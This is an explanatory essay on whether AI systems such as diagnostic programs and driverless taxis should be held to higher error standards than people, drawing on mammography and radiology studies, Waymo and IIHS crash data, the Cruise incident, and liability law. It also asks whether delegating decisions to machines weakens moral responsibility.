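# Whether machines should be held to higher standards than people for their errors, and whether delegating decisions to them weakens moral responsibility

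## What it means to hold a machine to a higher standard

Machines now read X-rays, drive taxis, calculate welfare debts, sort job applicants and pick out targets in war, all work in which mistakes can hurt people. An asymmetric standard, often called a double standard, is a requirement placed on a machine but not on a person doing the same task, or the reverse. Philosophers, lawyers and regulators disagree about when such a standard is fair. They also disagree about whether a person who hands a decision to a machine becomes less responsible for the result or only feels less responsible.

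If a radiologist or a program misses an early tumour that is visible on a breast-screening image, the patient loses the same months of treatment. Viberg Johansson, Dembrower and colleagues (2024), in *Women’s perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography*, put this comparison to 16 women at a Stockholm hospital where a program was already reading scans alongside radiologists. The women found a missed cancer devastating, but they accepted it far more readily from a radiologist than from a program. They reasoned that people make mistakes, while most of them expected healthcare technology to make none. Two gave a different reason, that a program's errors are systematic and so could be catastrophic, whereas one radiologist who misses a few cancers in a day does limited damage.

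These reasons are not equally good. Patients forgive a radiologist because people make mistakes, but that gives them no reason to prefer a larger risk of a missed tumour. The point about systematic errors does bear on risk. When decisions share one rule, model or data source, errors tend to occur together, and these correlated errors could make a program more dangerous than a radiologist with the same error rate. Someone might also object that the program cannot explain what it did, or that nobody answers for its mistake. Each of these concerns would justify a different kind of demand.

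### How people judge and how they should judge

Evidence that people are stricter with machines is fairly easy to find. *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* (Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues, 2023) describes a Copenhagen radiology department where a new program for diagnosing knee osteoarthritis got its first patient wrong. The team then asked staff what error rate they would accept in such readings. The 44 people whose answers they analysed would accept, on average, errors in 11.3% of cases from human readers and 6.8% from a program. The result is suggestive at best, because it came from a phone poll at a morning meeting, everyone answered the question about humans first, and the researchers excluded one outlier who would have allowed the program an 80% error rate.

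However, *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions*, a 2026 study, found that patients with an eye disease cared mainly about the error rate and whether anyone or anything checked the result. They cared little whether a human or a program did the reading. *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms for credit scoring*, a 2021 survey of 3,086 people in Germany, found that respondents underestimated algorithms' error rates and wanted rates even lower than their estimates. This is demanding, but it isn't in itself a double standard, since people may want the same of human experts.

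People do not always judge machines more harshly than humans. According to Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines*, people judge machines by consequences and humans more by their means. A World Economic Forum article (2021) reports that people rated machines slightly better than humans in some cases of unfairness and disloyalty, apparently because such acts look highly intentional when a person commits them. The same article reports that people preferred machines less once they saw the individual errors as well as the overall result. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion, the tendency to abandon an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it outperforms people.

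All of this describes how people judge machines. How people should judge them is a moral question that can't be settled by surveys, because a common attitude may be a prejudice or may reflect a morally relevant difference. Attitudes still matter in practice, because patients who refuse a safer program don't benefit from it.

### Errors, explanations and blame

People who argue about "higher standards" often have different demands in mind. One concerns accuracy, or how rarely a system must err before anyone may use it. Another concerns explanation, or what the people affected by a decision can expect to learn about the reasons for it. A third concerns blame and liability, which arise only after something has gone wrong.

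*Two Reasons for Subjecting Medical AI Systems to Lower Standards than Humans* (Mainz, Munch and Bjerring, 2023) points out that the philosophical debate has mostly been about transparency and that accuracy needs a debate of its own. On accuracy, it takes the unusual position that doctors may sometimes rely on a program slightly less accurate than a clinician, if the program is much cheaper or detects a deadly disease earlier.

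The best-known argument for holding machines and people to the same standard of explanation comes from John Zerilli and three co-authors. Hill reconstructs it in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* before rejecting it: opaque programs are at least as transparent as human decision makers, so the complaint that they should be more transparent is mistaken. Human explanations are unreliable. Van Oosterum (2025) notes in *Automated Technologies and Artificial Intelligence* that people often give reasons after the fact that do not reflect what moved them. But comparing human and machine explanations is difficult, because an explanation can give either causes or reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* separates the causes that lead to a decision from the reasons a rational agent would offer for it, and ties responsibility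 to the reasons. An engineer might trace every cause of a medical program's output without being able to give the patient a reason for it.

Liability also varies in whether it requires fault. Under fault-based liability, a victim must show that someone acted wrongly or carelessly, while under strict liability the defendant pays even without fault. *Controversies in the Application of AI in Radiology*, a 2025 article on Romanian practice, describes both in one department, where a radiologist's own liability requires fault but defects in medical equipment can bring civil liability without it.

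A machine can therefore be held to a higher standard than a person in one respect and a lower one in another. In June 2026 the UK government proposed requiring self-driving vehicles to match a "careful and competent" human driver, a level it places above the average driver. Yet the government saw no need for a standalone principle on explainability, as Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) reports. KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets* describes how driverless cars in the state were long exempt from the tickets human drivers receive. Since 1 July 2026, under the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), police may issue a notice to the manufacturer, which must pass it to the department within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks the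 incident as dangerous. A manufacturer that doesn't can lose its permit.

### Compared with whom

Holding a machine to a higher standard than people requires choosing which human performance to compare it with, and that choice can decide whether the machine passes. The Copenhagen program had an error rate of 13% when researchers tested it on outside data. Knowable Magazine's *AI won't replace radiologists but will change their jobs* gives 3 to 5% as the average human error rate across diagnostic images, which makes the program look very poor. But Lenskjold and colleagues cite human error rates of 10 to 14% for knee osteoarthritis, measured against experts, and the program's rate falls within that range. They add that even experts disagree about these images, so some of the "errors" may be differences of opinion.

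Mainz and colleagues consider comparing the machine with the best clinician, the worst, the average or the one who is reasonably available. They settle on the best clinician reasonably available for the decision. The best clinician overall cannot read every scan and needs time off, while a poor clinician who happens to be free would be too low a standard. In practice, the comparison is usually with the person the program replaced.

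Regulators face the same choice with driverless cars. *Automated vehicles* (2026), the UK government's consultation document, lists three possible safety standards proposed by the Law Commissions, the official law-reform bodies: a competent and careful human driver, a human driver who does not cause a fault accident, and better overall safety than the average driver's. The average includes people who drive drunk, tired or looking at their phones, whereas the "careful and competent" standard excludes them. That standard is already the legal benchmark for human driving, according to the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*. A driverless car held to it therefore faces the same standard as people do in law, but a higher one than people meet on the road. Whether that is a double standard depends on whether the car is compared with how people drive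 or how they ought to drive.

*Nirvana AI Governance* (2025) accuses some policymakers of judging AI against a zero-risk ideal instead of the real alternative. This criticism is fair to anyone who would keep a worse human system because the better machine has flaws. It is not fair to someone who asks for more than the average person delivers and can show that more is achievable. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level of accuracy", as quoted in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026), but that phrase doesn't specify whether to compare them with people or with an ideal.

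### What an error rate leaves out

Mainz and colleagues define accuracy as the share of predictions that are correct:

accuracy = (true positives + true negatives) / all predictions

A false positive, such as a tumour reported where there is none, lowers accuracy by the same amount as a false negative, such as a missed tumour. Two readers with nearly the same accuracy can therefore make different mistakes. *Artificial intelligence-guided distal radius fracture detection on plain radiographs*, a 2025 study of broken wrists, found that a program was 94.8% accurate on side-view images and an orthopaedic surgeon 96.1%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The program raised six false alarms and missed 24 fractures, while the surgeon raised one false alarm and missed 22 fractures.

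A program may fail on cases that people find easy. *Can artificial intelligence pass the Fellowship of the Royal College of Radiologists* (2022) reports how a program and 26 radiologists did on a mock version of a British radiology examination. Of 148 images that more than 90% of the radiologists read correctly, the program got 14 wrong. It marked a fracture on a child's shoulder that all 26 radiologists had recognised as normal. Programs have improved since then, but a supervisor who expects human mistakes may still look for errors in the wrong places.

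Errors also differ in severity. The women in Stockholm said they would rather return for an unnecessary scan than have someone overlook a cancer. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) argues that refusing food stamps to a family that needs them is almost certainly worse for society than granting them to a family that does not. How officials use a prediction matters just as much. *AI Mismatches* (2025) compares two tools from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool scores families reported for possible child neglect or abuse, and a false positive can expose a family to an investigation. Hello Baby offers help to new parents, and a false positive produces an offer that the family can decline. The same error rate could be tolerable in Hello Baby and unacceptable in the screening tool.

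A standard can also address who bears the errors. Suppose a program judges 1,000 people and gets 50 wrong, an accuracy of 95%. If 100 of those people belong to a minority and 40 of the errors fall on them, the program fails 40% of the minority and about 1% of everyone else. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) concludes that high average accuracy is not enough when errors concentrate on vulnerable groups. RoSPA, a British accident-prevention charity, warned the government that aggregate comparisons can also mask differences in human driving, which varies with experience, impairment and conditions.

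### The parity principle

The simplest case against double standards is the parity principle, the view that a machine may be used whenever it does no more harm than the person it would replace. Set out as an argument, it runs:

1. In a given task, the machine does no more harm in total than the person it would replace.
2. If the total is no greater, then it makes no difference who suffers the harm, or whether the errors come singly or all together.
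3. Apart from harm, nothing counts strongly enough against using the machine, including a missing explanation or the loss of a person who answers for the decision.
4. Therefore people may use the machine for that task.

The conclusion follows from the three premises, so anyone who rejects it must reject at least one of them, and all three can be challenged. Premise 1 depends partly on measurement and partly on what the machine is compared with; driverless taxis and medical diagnosis test it. Robodebt, an Australian scheme that calculated welfare debts automatically, and hiring software shared by many employers test premise 2. Premise 3 is harder to defend when patients want explanations, when people cheat through a machine, and above all when machines help decide whom to kill.

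The principle gives a sufficient condition for using a machine, but it doesn't settle whether a machine that does more harm is ever acceptable. So it is compatible with the lower accuracy standard that Mainz and colleagues defend. They allow lower accuracy only where the money saved brings a net medical gain elsewhere, and they accept that no number of cured headaches might ever justify a few extra deaths. If we count harm broadly enough, their less accurate program could even satisfy premise 1.

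### Being responsible and feeling responsible

Something is causally responsible for an event if it brought the event about, as a storm or a faulty brake can. Someone who is morally responsible for an event is a fitting target of blame or praise. Van Oosterum explains that people usually think blame is fitting only if the person intended the outcome or could reasonably have foreseen it. Legal responsibility determines who faces punishment or must compensate a victim. A person can have one kind of responsibility without another. For example, a driver who runs into the back of a car that braked for no apparent reason may have to pay for the damage without deserving any blame.

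All of these concern something that has already happened. Responsibility can also be a duty to take care, which a company has before its product hurts anyone.

A program can cause harm, but van Oosterum doubts that it makes sense to blame one, since blame is fitting only for something that can feel guilt. If no person meets the conditions for blame either, philosophers call the result a responsibility gap. Strict liability can still provide the victim with compensation, but it doesn't settle whether anyone did wrong. The more common difficulty may be that too many people could be held responsible. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, a 2025 review, explains that legal doctrine traditionally held clinicians liable, but a program's error now raises the question of whether the doctor or the developer should be.

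How responsible people feel can differ from how responsible they are. A careful driver may feel lifelong guilt over hitting a child who ran into the road, and a manager may feel nothing about a cruel policy that she chose. If experiments show that people feel less guilt when a machine carries out their decision, that alone does not show that they are less to blame. The weaker guilt may still matter a great deal, because expecting to feel guilty is one of the things that stop people from doing wrong.

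### Three things called distancing

Writers on this subject often say that technology "distances" people from what they do. Moral distance is a separation in space, knowledge or number of steps that makes people give less weight to the victims of their acts. The word covers several situations, which affect responsibility in different ways.

A person who harms someone from a distance still makes the decision to do so. A drone pilot thousands of kilometres away may still watch the target, choose the moment and fire. The pilot can have as much control and foresight as a soldier on the spot, or more, and distance alone does not remove any of the ordinary conditions for blame.

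Delegation means handing a task or decision to another agent, human or machine, while keeping the power to assign it. It doesn't require physical distance. The Copenhagen hospital's program was meant to assist staff, but staff in the same building delegated the initial decision to it. It sorted patients without immediate supervision, and a radiologist or trained radiographer read the images later. How delegation affects responsibility depends on what the person delegating knows about the agent, what instructions they give, and whether they could step in.

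Approval in name only is harder to see, because a person still officially decides. It occurs when someone must approve the recommendations of a decision-support system but has too little time, information or authority to refuse them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that armed forces officially keep "humans in the loop" even as AI reduces human input, especially where speed is crucial. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it adequately, can have the same effect without any time pressure. So can the fear of a lawsuit. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) cites American experiments in which lay jurors were more likely to hold physicians liable for rejecting a program's advice. Doctors who know this have a reason to agree with the program that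 is unrelated to the patient's care.

A signature on a decision is therefore weak evidence of who made it. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) suggests that the best safeguard might be to test each oversight arrangement empirically for automation bias, but expects European lawmakers and standards bodies to be reluctant to impose that cost on every high-risk system.

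## How safe driverless taxis must be

The premise of the parity argument is that the machine does no more harm than the person it replaces. Driverless taxis are a good test of that premise because they use the same streets as human drivers and American operators must report their crashes to the government. The largest operator in the United States is Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

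### What the crash data show

Waymo estimates how many crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and compares this with its own count, regardless of fault. The percentages below are Waymo's. The totals in the first three rows are calculated from those percentages and the number of crashes Waymo believes it avoided. The intervals are rough, allowing for chance variation in Waymo's count but treating the human figure as exact.

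| Kind of crash | Human drivers (estimate) | Waymo | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any airbag deployed | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Injury, pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Injury, cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Injury, motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |
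| Injury, vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94–98% |
| Injury, one vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36–58% |

The smallest reduction is in rear-end collisions, which often depend on the driver behind. An earlier peer-reviewed analysis of 56.7 million miles found the same 96% reduction in injury crashes at intersections, with an interval of 87 to 99% (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*).

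Waymo calculates the human crash rate from crashes that police recorded in the same counties, counting only passenger vehicles and leaving out freeways. It gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, since busy districts have more crashes. It also raises the human rate for injury crashes, because a federal study estimated that about 32% of them never reach the police. This correction favors Waymo, but without it the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag deployments or serious injuries. It lacks the data to adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are generally higher late at night.

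The serious-injury result is based on very few crashes. Waymo includes a crash in this category only if a police report confirms how bad the injury was, and it marks the severity as unknown if it can't get the report in time. Three more confirmed cases would lower the reduction from 95% to about 90%.

A company has an interest in such results, so it matters that outsiders have checked them. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, published *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* in July 2026. It covers about 50 million driverless miles. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people must report to the police, and 81% fewer injury crashes, than human drivers in the same places. The overall reduction was 76% in Phoenix but 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher.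 The full study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh and colleagues, 2026), found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did. However, the researchers had to work from crash descriptions that the operators had written.

Some of the safety advantage of driverless taxis comes from often carrying no passengers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared the severity of driverless and human crashes in federal records and found that about half of the driverless cars had no passenger. Someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the human ones. When Jang counted only driverless cars with passengers, the driverless figure rose to 44%, so empty cars explained about 42% of the gap. Having fewer people in cars to injure benefits the public, but it isn't evidence of better driving. Waymo points out, however, that its airbags fire whether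 or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes that set off airbags fell by about as much as injury crashes.

### Why deaths are harder to compare

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison of deaths, which it counts together with serious injuries. It says its cars have not yet driven far enough for a difference in deaths alone to be statistically significant.

Deaths are rare for each mile driven. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, estimated 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles for the United States in 2024. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) gives a formula for how far a vehicle must travel without a single harmful event to show that its rate is below a chosen limit:

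distance = −ln(α) / limit

Here α is the chance of passing a vehicle that is no better than the limit. Engineers often set α at 5%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the distance is 3 divided by 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, or 250 million miles. A fleet exactly as dangerous as the national average would be expected to have about three deaths over that distance, with only a 5% chance of having none.

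Any deaths would increase the distance the fleet needs to support the same conclusion, to about 395 million miles for one death and about 525 million for two. A company also has to fix the distance in advance. If it could keep driving after a death until the figures looked better, it would be more likely to pass by luck.

Waymo has driven more than 250 million miles, but at the national death rate that distance would produce only about 3.3 deaths. Even if its cars were no safer than average, there would be about a 16% chance of one death or none. The national rate is also a poor comparison because it includes freeways and fast rural roads. By the time a fleet has driven 500 million miles, the company will have replaced the software it used at the start.

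To get round this problem, Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated their software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who initiated it and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This gives some reason for optimism, but the simulations don't cover deaths that only a machine would cause. The table's first row is better evidence. It shows three crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58. It would be surprising if cars that were so rarely in crashes with serious injuries had fatal crashes as often as human drivers.

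### The cost of waiting

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, made the best-known case for early use in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They compared allowing driverless cars onto the market once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. They modelled each policy in hundreds of possible futures, which differed in how quickly the cars improved and how many people used them. Early release saved more lives than waiting in nearly all of the futures over the short term and in all of them over the long term. In some, the difference was more than half a million lives.

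Kalra and Groves had to guess how safe the cars would be. Waymo's current cars appear to have passed the pair's 75% threshold for injuries, though nobody can yet say the same for deaths. Kalra and Groves's argument now matters more for a new company whose cars are only slightly safer than human drivers.

A simple calculation shows what the argument depends on. About 39,000 people died on American roads in 2024. Suppose that driverless cars could take over a tenth of all driving and that they were half as deadly as human drivers:

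lives saved each year = 39,000 × 0.10 × 0.50 = 1,950

If regulators waited ten years for cars that are 90% safer, about 19,500 more people would die than if they allowed driverless cars earlier. After that, either policy would save about 3,510 lives a year. Waiting has no benefit in this calculation because the cars released early improve just as fast as the ones held back.

The strongest reply is that a few terrible crashes could turn the public against driverless cars. A backlash would have to delay the better cars by more than five and a half years to cancel out the 19,500 lives saved. But if the first cars were only 10% safer than people, early release would save 3,900 lives over the decade, and a delay of little more than a year would cancel that out. The case for early release is therefore strong only if the first cars are much safer than people.

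The calculation also assumes that each driverless mile replaces a human one. Waymo argues that its service could increase crashes only if it raised total mileage by over 80%. The margin is larger at Waymo's own injury rate, since its cars could drive more than five times the miles they replaced before causing as many injury crashes. But when someone takes a robotaxi instead of a train, the trip replaces no human driving and adds a small risk to the streets.

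### How much safety people want

*How safe is safe enough?* (2021), by Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan, examined what would persuade people to give up driving. Across three studies with 4,566 participants, the researchers found that people would be reluctant to use driverless cars that didn't meet extremely high safety standards. The two causes were algorithm aversion and most people's belief that they drive better than average. To a driver who believes she is safer than 80% of people, a car as safe as the average driver seems more dangerous than driving herself. The researchers found these attitudes hard to change.

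More recent surveys suggest that distrust remains common. In early 2025 the American Automobile Association found that 13% of US drivers would trust riding in a self-driving vehicle and about six in ten would be afraid to. These answers measure fear rather than the level of safety people would require, so they don't give regulators a target. Fear can also come from losing control. *Nirvana AI Governance* cites research by Cass Sunstein and Jared Gaffe that lists a desire for agency among the causes of algorithm aversion.

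In the Governors Highway Safety Association's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, the head of the association, which represents state road-safety offices, objects that people have expected driverless cars to be "flawless" while accepting the deaths that human drivers cause.

Although many people overrate their driving, some drivers really are much safer than average. If a sober, experienced driver switched to a car that was only as safe as the average driver, the risk to her and everyone around her would go up. The worst drivers would reduce the risk by switching, but they might not be the ones who switch. For taxi passengers, the relevant comparison is with professional drivers, but Waymo knows of no public data that covers both those drivers' crashes and the miles they drive.

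### Reasons to ask for more than parity

Pedestrians, unlike passengers, don't consent to the risks of driverless taxis. This is a good reason to demand evidence of safety before a company puts its cars on public streets, but a weaker reason to demand that they be safer than human drivers, since pedestrians don't consent to the risks of human driving either. Pedestrians also seem to be among those who gain most from Waymo's cars, which had 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

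The risk is still uneven, because drivers endanger one another about equally, while a taxi company endangers people who can't endanger it in return. The legal theorist George Fletcher argued in 1972 that victims of such one-sided risks deserve compensation even when nobody was careless. That is a good argument about who should pay, but it doesn't show that a car which injures fewer people than human drivers do should stay off the road.

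Driverless cars also crash in unfamiliar ways. Jang found that in sideswipes between vehicles going in the same direction, the driverless car was standing still in 65% of cases, compared with 6% for human-driven cars. A car that stops where no person would stop could cause crashes in which another driver appears to be at fault. If this were common, we would expect Waymo's cars to be rear-ended unusually often, but Teoh and colleagues found that they were rear-ended 40% less often than human-driven cars. Unfamiliar crashes deserve investigation because other road users may not know how to avoid them, but strangeness alone is no reason to give them extra weight.

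A safer fleet could still move harm from one group to another. Suppose that driverless cars prevented 100 deaths among people in cars and caused 20 more among cyclists. Total deaths would fall by 80, but cyclists could fairly complain that they had been put at greater risk to make others safer. Under the parity principle, only the total matters, so this complaint would not count. Waymo's figures show large reductions in harm to pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, so the complaint currently has little force against its cars. The figures are too coarse to rule out a higher risk for some smaller group, such as wheelchair users.

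The case is different when driverless taxis change who gets hurt without putting any group at higher risk. Some people injured by a driverless taxi would have been unharmed if a person had been driving, and others who escape injury would have been hurt by a human driver. Almost every safety measure changes who gets hurt. Early airbags killed some children and small adults who might otherwise have survived the crash. Regulators kept airbags but required safer designs.

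The best reason for a higher standard is that companies can do more about their mistakes than individual drivers can. A person who learns from a near miss improves only their own driving, whereas Waymo can change the software in every car. In late 2025 Waymo recalled its software after its taxis repeatedly passed stopped school buses illegally, and the Austin school district reported that violations had continued after an earlier update. One person illegally passing a bus is little evidence of how others drive, but if one Waymo car does it, the rest of the fleet may well do the same, and the company can be expected to find out why.

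But this is a stronger argument for raising the standard once the cars are in use than for setting a high barrier before release. A company that could cheaply prevent 50 injuries a year and doesn't has done wrong, even if its cars are already safer than human drivers. Keeping those cars off the road until they had no such faults, however, would leave people exposed to more dangerous human drivers.

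### Cruise and the standard of honesty

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car braked but hit her, then stopped. Its software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

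The two parts of the crash should be judged differently, because even a careful person might not have avoided the first impact, but almost any driver who had just hit someone would have stayed put and looked for her. Injury crashes per mile are a poor measure of this event because they include it as a single crash, regardless of how much worse the second part made it.

Cruise committed a separate wrong in how it reported the crash. The California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's permits that month and complained that Cruise had shown officials a video that ended before the dragging. Lawyers hired by Cruise concluded that its staff had tried to play the full video over a bad connection and then failed to mention the dragging. NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty over incomplete crash reports. In November 2024 Cruise admitted filing a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000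 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service the following month.

If Cruise's cars had been twice as safe as human drivers, that could have justified keeping them on the road after the crash, but it would not have excused the company's incomplete report. And if the company had reported everything at once, its software would still have needed fixing. The main drawback of demanding safer driving is that too high a standard may keep out cars that would save lives. A strict disclosure rule keeps out only companies that won't follow it.

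Every other claim about safety also depends on disclosure, since much of the evidence comes from the companies. Jang used a language model to read the operators' descriptions of crashes and work out which vehicle had struck the other. The recorded points of contact showed that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle in 26 cases, but the model recognised only seven of them. Jang blames the way the operators framed the events. This is a good reason to require sensor data as well as a written account, though it doesn't show that anyone lied. A duty of honesty isn't new, since people who hit someone must also stop and identify themselves. The duty can fairly be stricter for a company, which holds nearly all the evidence and uses it to seek permission to run thousands of cars.

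### Careful drivers, defective products and reasonable computers

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government's safety principles must aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers and to make the roads safer overall. The Act also makes it a crime for companies to withhold safety information or give false information, with a more serious offence if someone dies or is seriously injured. The principles were still out for consultation in June 2026, and the government has aimed to have the full system working in the second half of 2027.

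"Careful and competent" is a sensible standard but hard to measure. Waymo has a model of a sober, attentive driver, but can't calculate that driver's crash rate because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state. Still, the gap between Waymo and the average driver is wide enough to allow a rough answer. Even if half of the human injury crashes in Waymo's comparison involved drunk, tired or distracted drivers, removing those crashes but keeping the miles would leave Waymo's count about 64% below the remaining human count.

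Averages can't show whether a car drove carefully on a particular occasion. Hawkins, in *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries*, reports that a Waymo taxi struck a child in Santa Monica. The company said the car had braked from about 17 miles an hour to under 6, and an attentive person would have hit the child at about 14. Even if that's true, the car's fast reaction wouldn't make up for any failure to anticipate danger. The crash happened near a school, and a careful driver might have been going more slowly before the child appeared.

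Courts and lawmakers must also decide who pays after a crash. A human driver is normally liable only for negligence, the failure to take reasonable care, whereas the maker of a product can be liable even without negligence, which is called strict liability. But the victim usually still has to prove that the product was defective. In design cases, many American courts ask whether a reasonable alternative would have been safer, a test that resembles negligence and may require expensive experts. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. Britain has taken a simpler route for victims since 2018. The insurer pays when an insured self-driving vehicle causes a crash while driving itself, and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible.

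The legal scholar Ryan Abbott objects to treating a safer machine more harshly than the person it replaces. In *The Reasonable Computer* (2018), he proposes that if a supplier can show that its computer is safer than a reasonable person, courts should judge the computer's conduct by negligence, asking whether a reasonable person would have caused the injury, without having to examine the design. If a child ran out in front of a driverless taxi so late that no person could have stopped, the supplier wouldn't be liable, just as a careful driver wouldn't be. The supplier would be liable if the taxi dragged someone after a crash, since a reasonable person would have stopped. Abbott hopes that his rule, which is still a proposal, would encourage companies to replace dangerous drivers sooner by lowering their liability.

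The main weakness of Abbott's rule is that it reduces the company's incentive to improve safety. For example, a $5 million change to a fleet's software might prevent 100 injuries that no human driver could have avoided, each costing the victim $100,000. The change would prevent $10 million of harm, but under Abbott's rule the company would owe nothing for those injuries, so it would have no legal reason to spend the money. Under product liability, its failure to make a change that costs half as much as the harm would be good evidence of a defect. Abbott's rule would also leave the victims to bear their own losses, although the company could spread the cost across millions of rides.

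Abbott partly anticipates the first problem. He argues that once safer machines become common, the law should judge everyone's conduct, including that of human drivers, against a reasonable computer instead of a reasonable person. A person could then be negligent for a crash that a machine would have avoided, even if no human could have. This would remove the double standard, but it would also hold people to a level of care that they could reach only by letting the machine drive.

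## Medical diagnosis and the demand for accuracy and explanation

A patient may want a diagnosis to be explained as well as correct, whereas a taxi passenger rarely needs to know why the car changed lanes. Accuracy and explanation can conflict because the most accurate programs are often the hardest to understand. The evidence on accuracy is unusually good for breast screening, because Swedish researchers have finished a randomised trial in more than 100,000 women.

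### The Swedish mammography trial

In standard Swedish screening, two radiologists read each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. The MASAI trial compared this with a method in which a program first scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* describes how one radiologist then read the scans scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10. The program also helped the radiologists spot suspicious areas.

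Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of the two methods, and later excluded 19 of them. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Sánchez (2026) presents them alongside the trial's earlier findings in *Augmentation or erosion?*.

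| Result | With the program | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

An interval cancer is one that appears after a clear screening, either before the next appointment or within two years of the last. The trial used interval cancers as its main measure of missed cancers, although some of these tumours may have been too small to see at the screening.

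With the program, screening found 29% more cancers, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Both groups had about 15 false alarms for every 1,000 healthy women, and the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. The evidence on missed cancers is weaker. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports a 12% reduction in later diagnoses, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The researchers had set out to show only that the new method was no more than 20% worse on this measure, and the result narrowly met that standard.

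The table also contains a puzzle. With the program, screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only about 0.2 fewer appeared later. Some of the others may be tumours that would have caused symptoms after more than two years, in which case finding them early could be a real benefit. Others may be tumours that would never have caused any trouble, and those women had treatment for nothing. The higher sensitivity can't settle this, because it is simply the number of cancers found at screening divided by all the cancers found:

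sensitivity = 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) = 80.5%

A harmless tumour raises this figure as much as a dangerous one. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, is optimistic because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. This is encouraging, but the trial did not measure deaths or unnecessary treatment.

For the parity principle, MASAI is strong evidence that a program can take over the second radiologist's work on most scans. It is much weaker evidence about a program working alone, because a radiologist read every scan. MASAI also tested only one version of the software. On past mammograms, a newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers, up from 87.1%, but both versions gave it to only about 45% of interval cancers. A hospital that cites MASAI in support of the newer version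 is assuming that better scores on old scans will lead to better decisions by radiologists.

### The case for equal standards of explanation

The MASAI trial does not show why a particular woman's scan scored 10. Deep-learning programs learn to sort images by adjusting a very large number of internal connections during training, and even their developers may be unable to say which features of a scan produced its score. In 2018 a House of Lords committee concluded that nobody should use an AI system with a substantial impact on people's lives unless it could produce a full explanation of its decisions, even if this meant waiting for better technology.

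Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, object that this asks more of programs than anyone asks of people. Hill puts their argument in this form:

1. Opaque programs are at least as transparent as human decision makers.
2. If they are, then it is a mistake to demand that they be more transparent.
3. Therefore, it is a mistake to demand that opaque programs be more transparent.

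In support of premise 1, Zerilli and colleagues argue that people often don't know why they decided as they did. A loan officer may favour a well-dressed applicant and later cite the applicant's finances. Judges have to give reasons, but nobody can inspect how they weighed the evidence, and appeal courts are reluctant to overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was credible. Similarly, a radiologist may feel that a shadow looks wrong without being able to say why.

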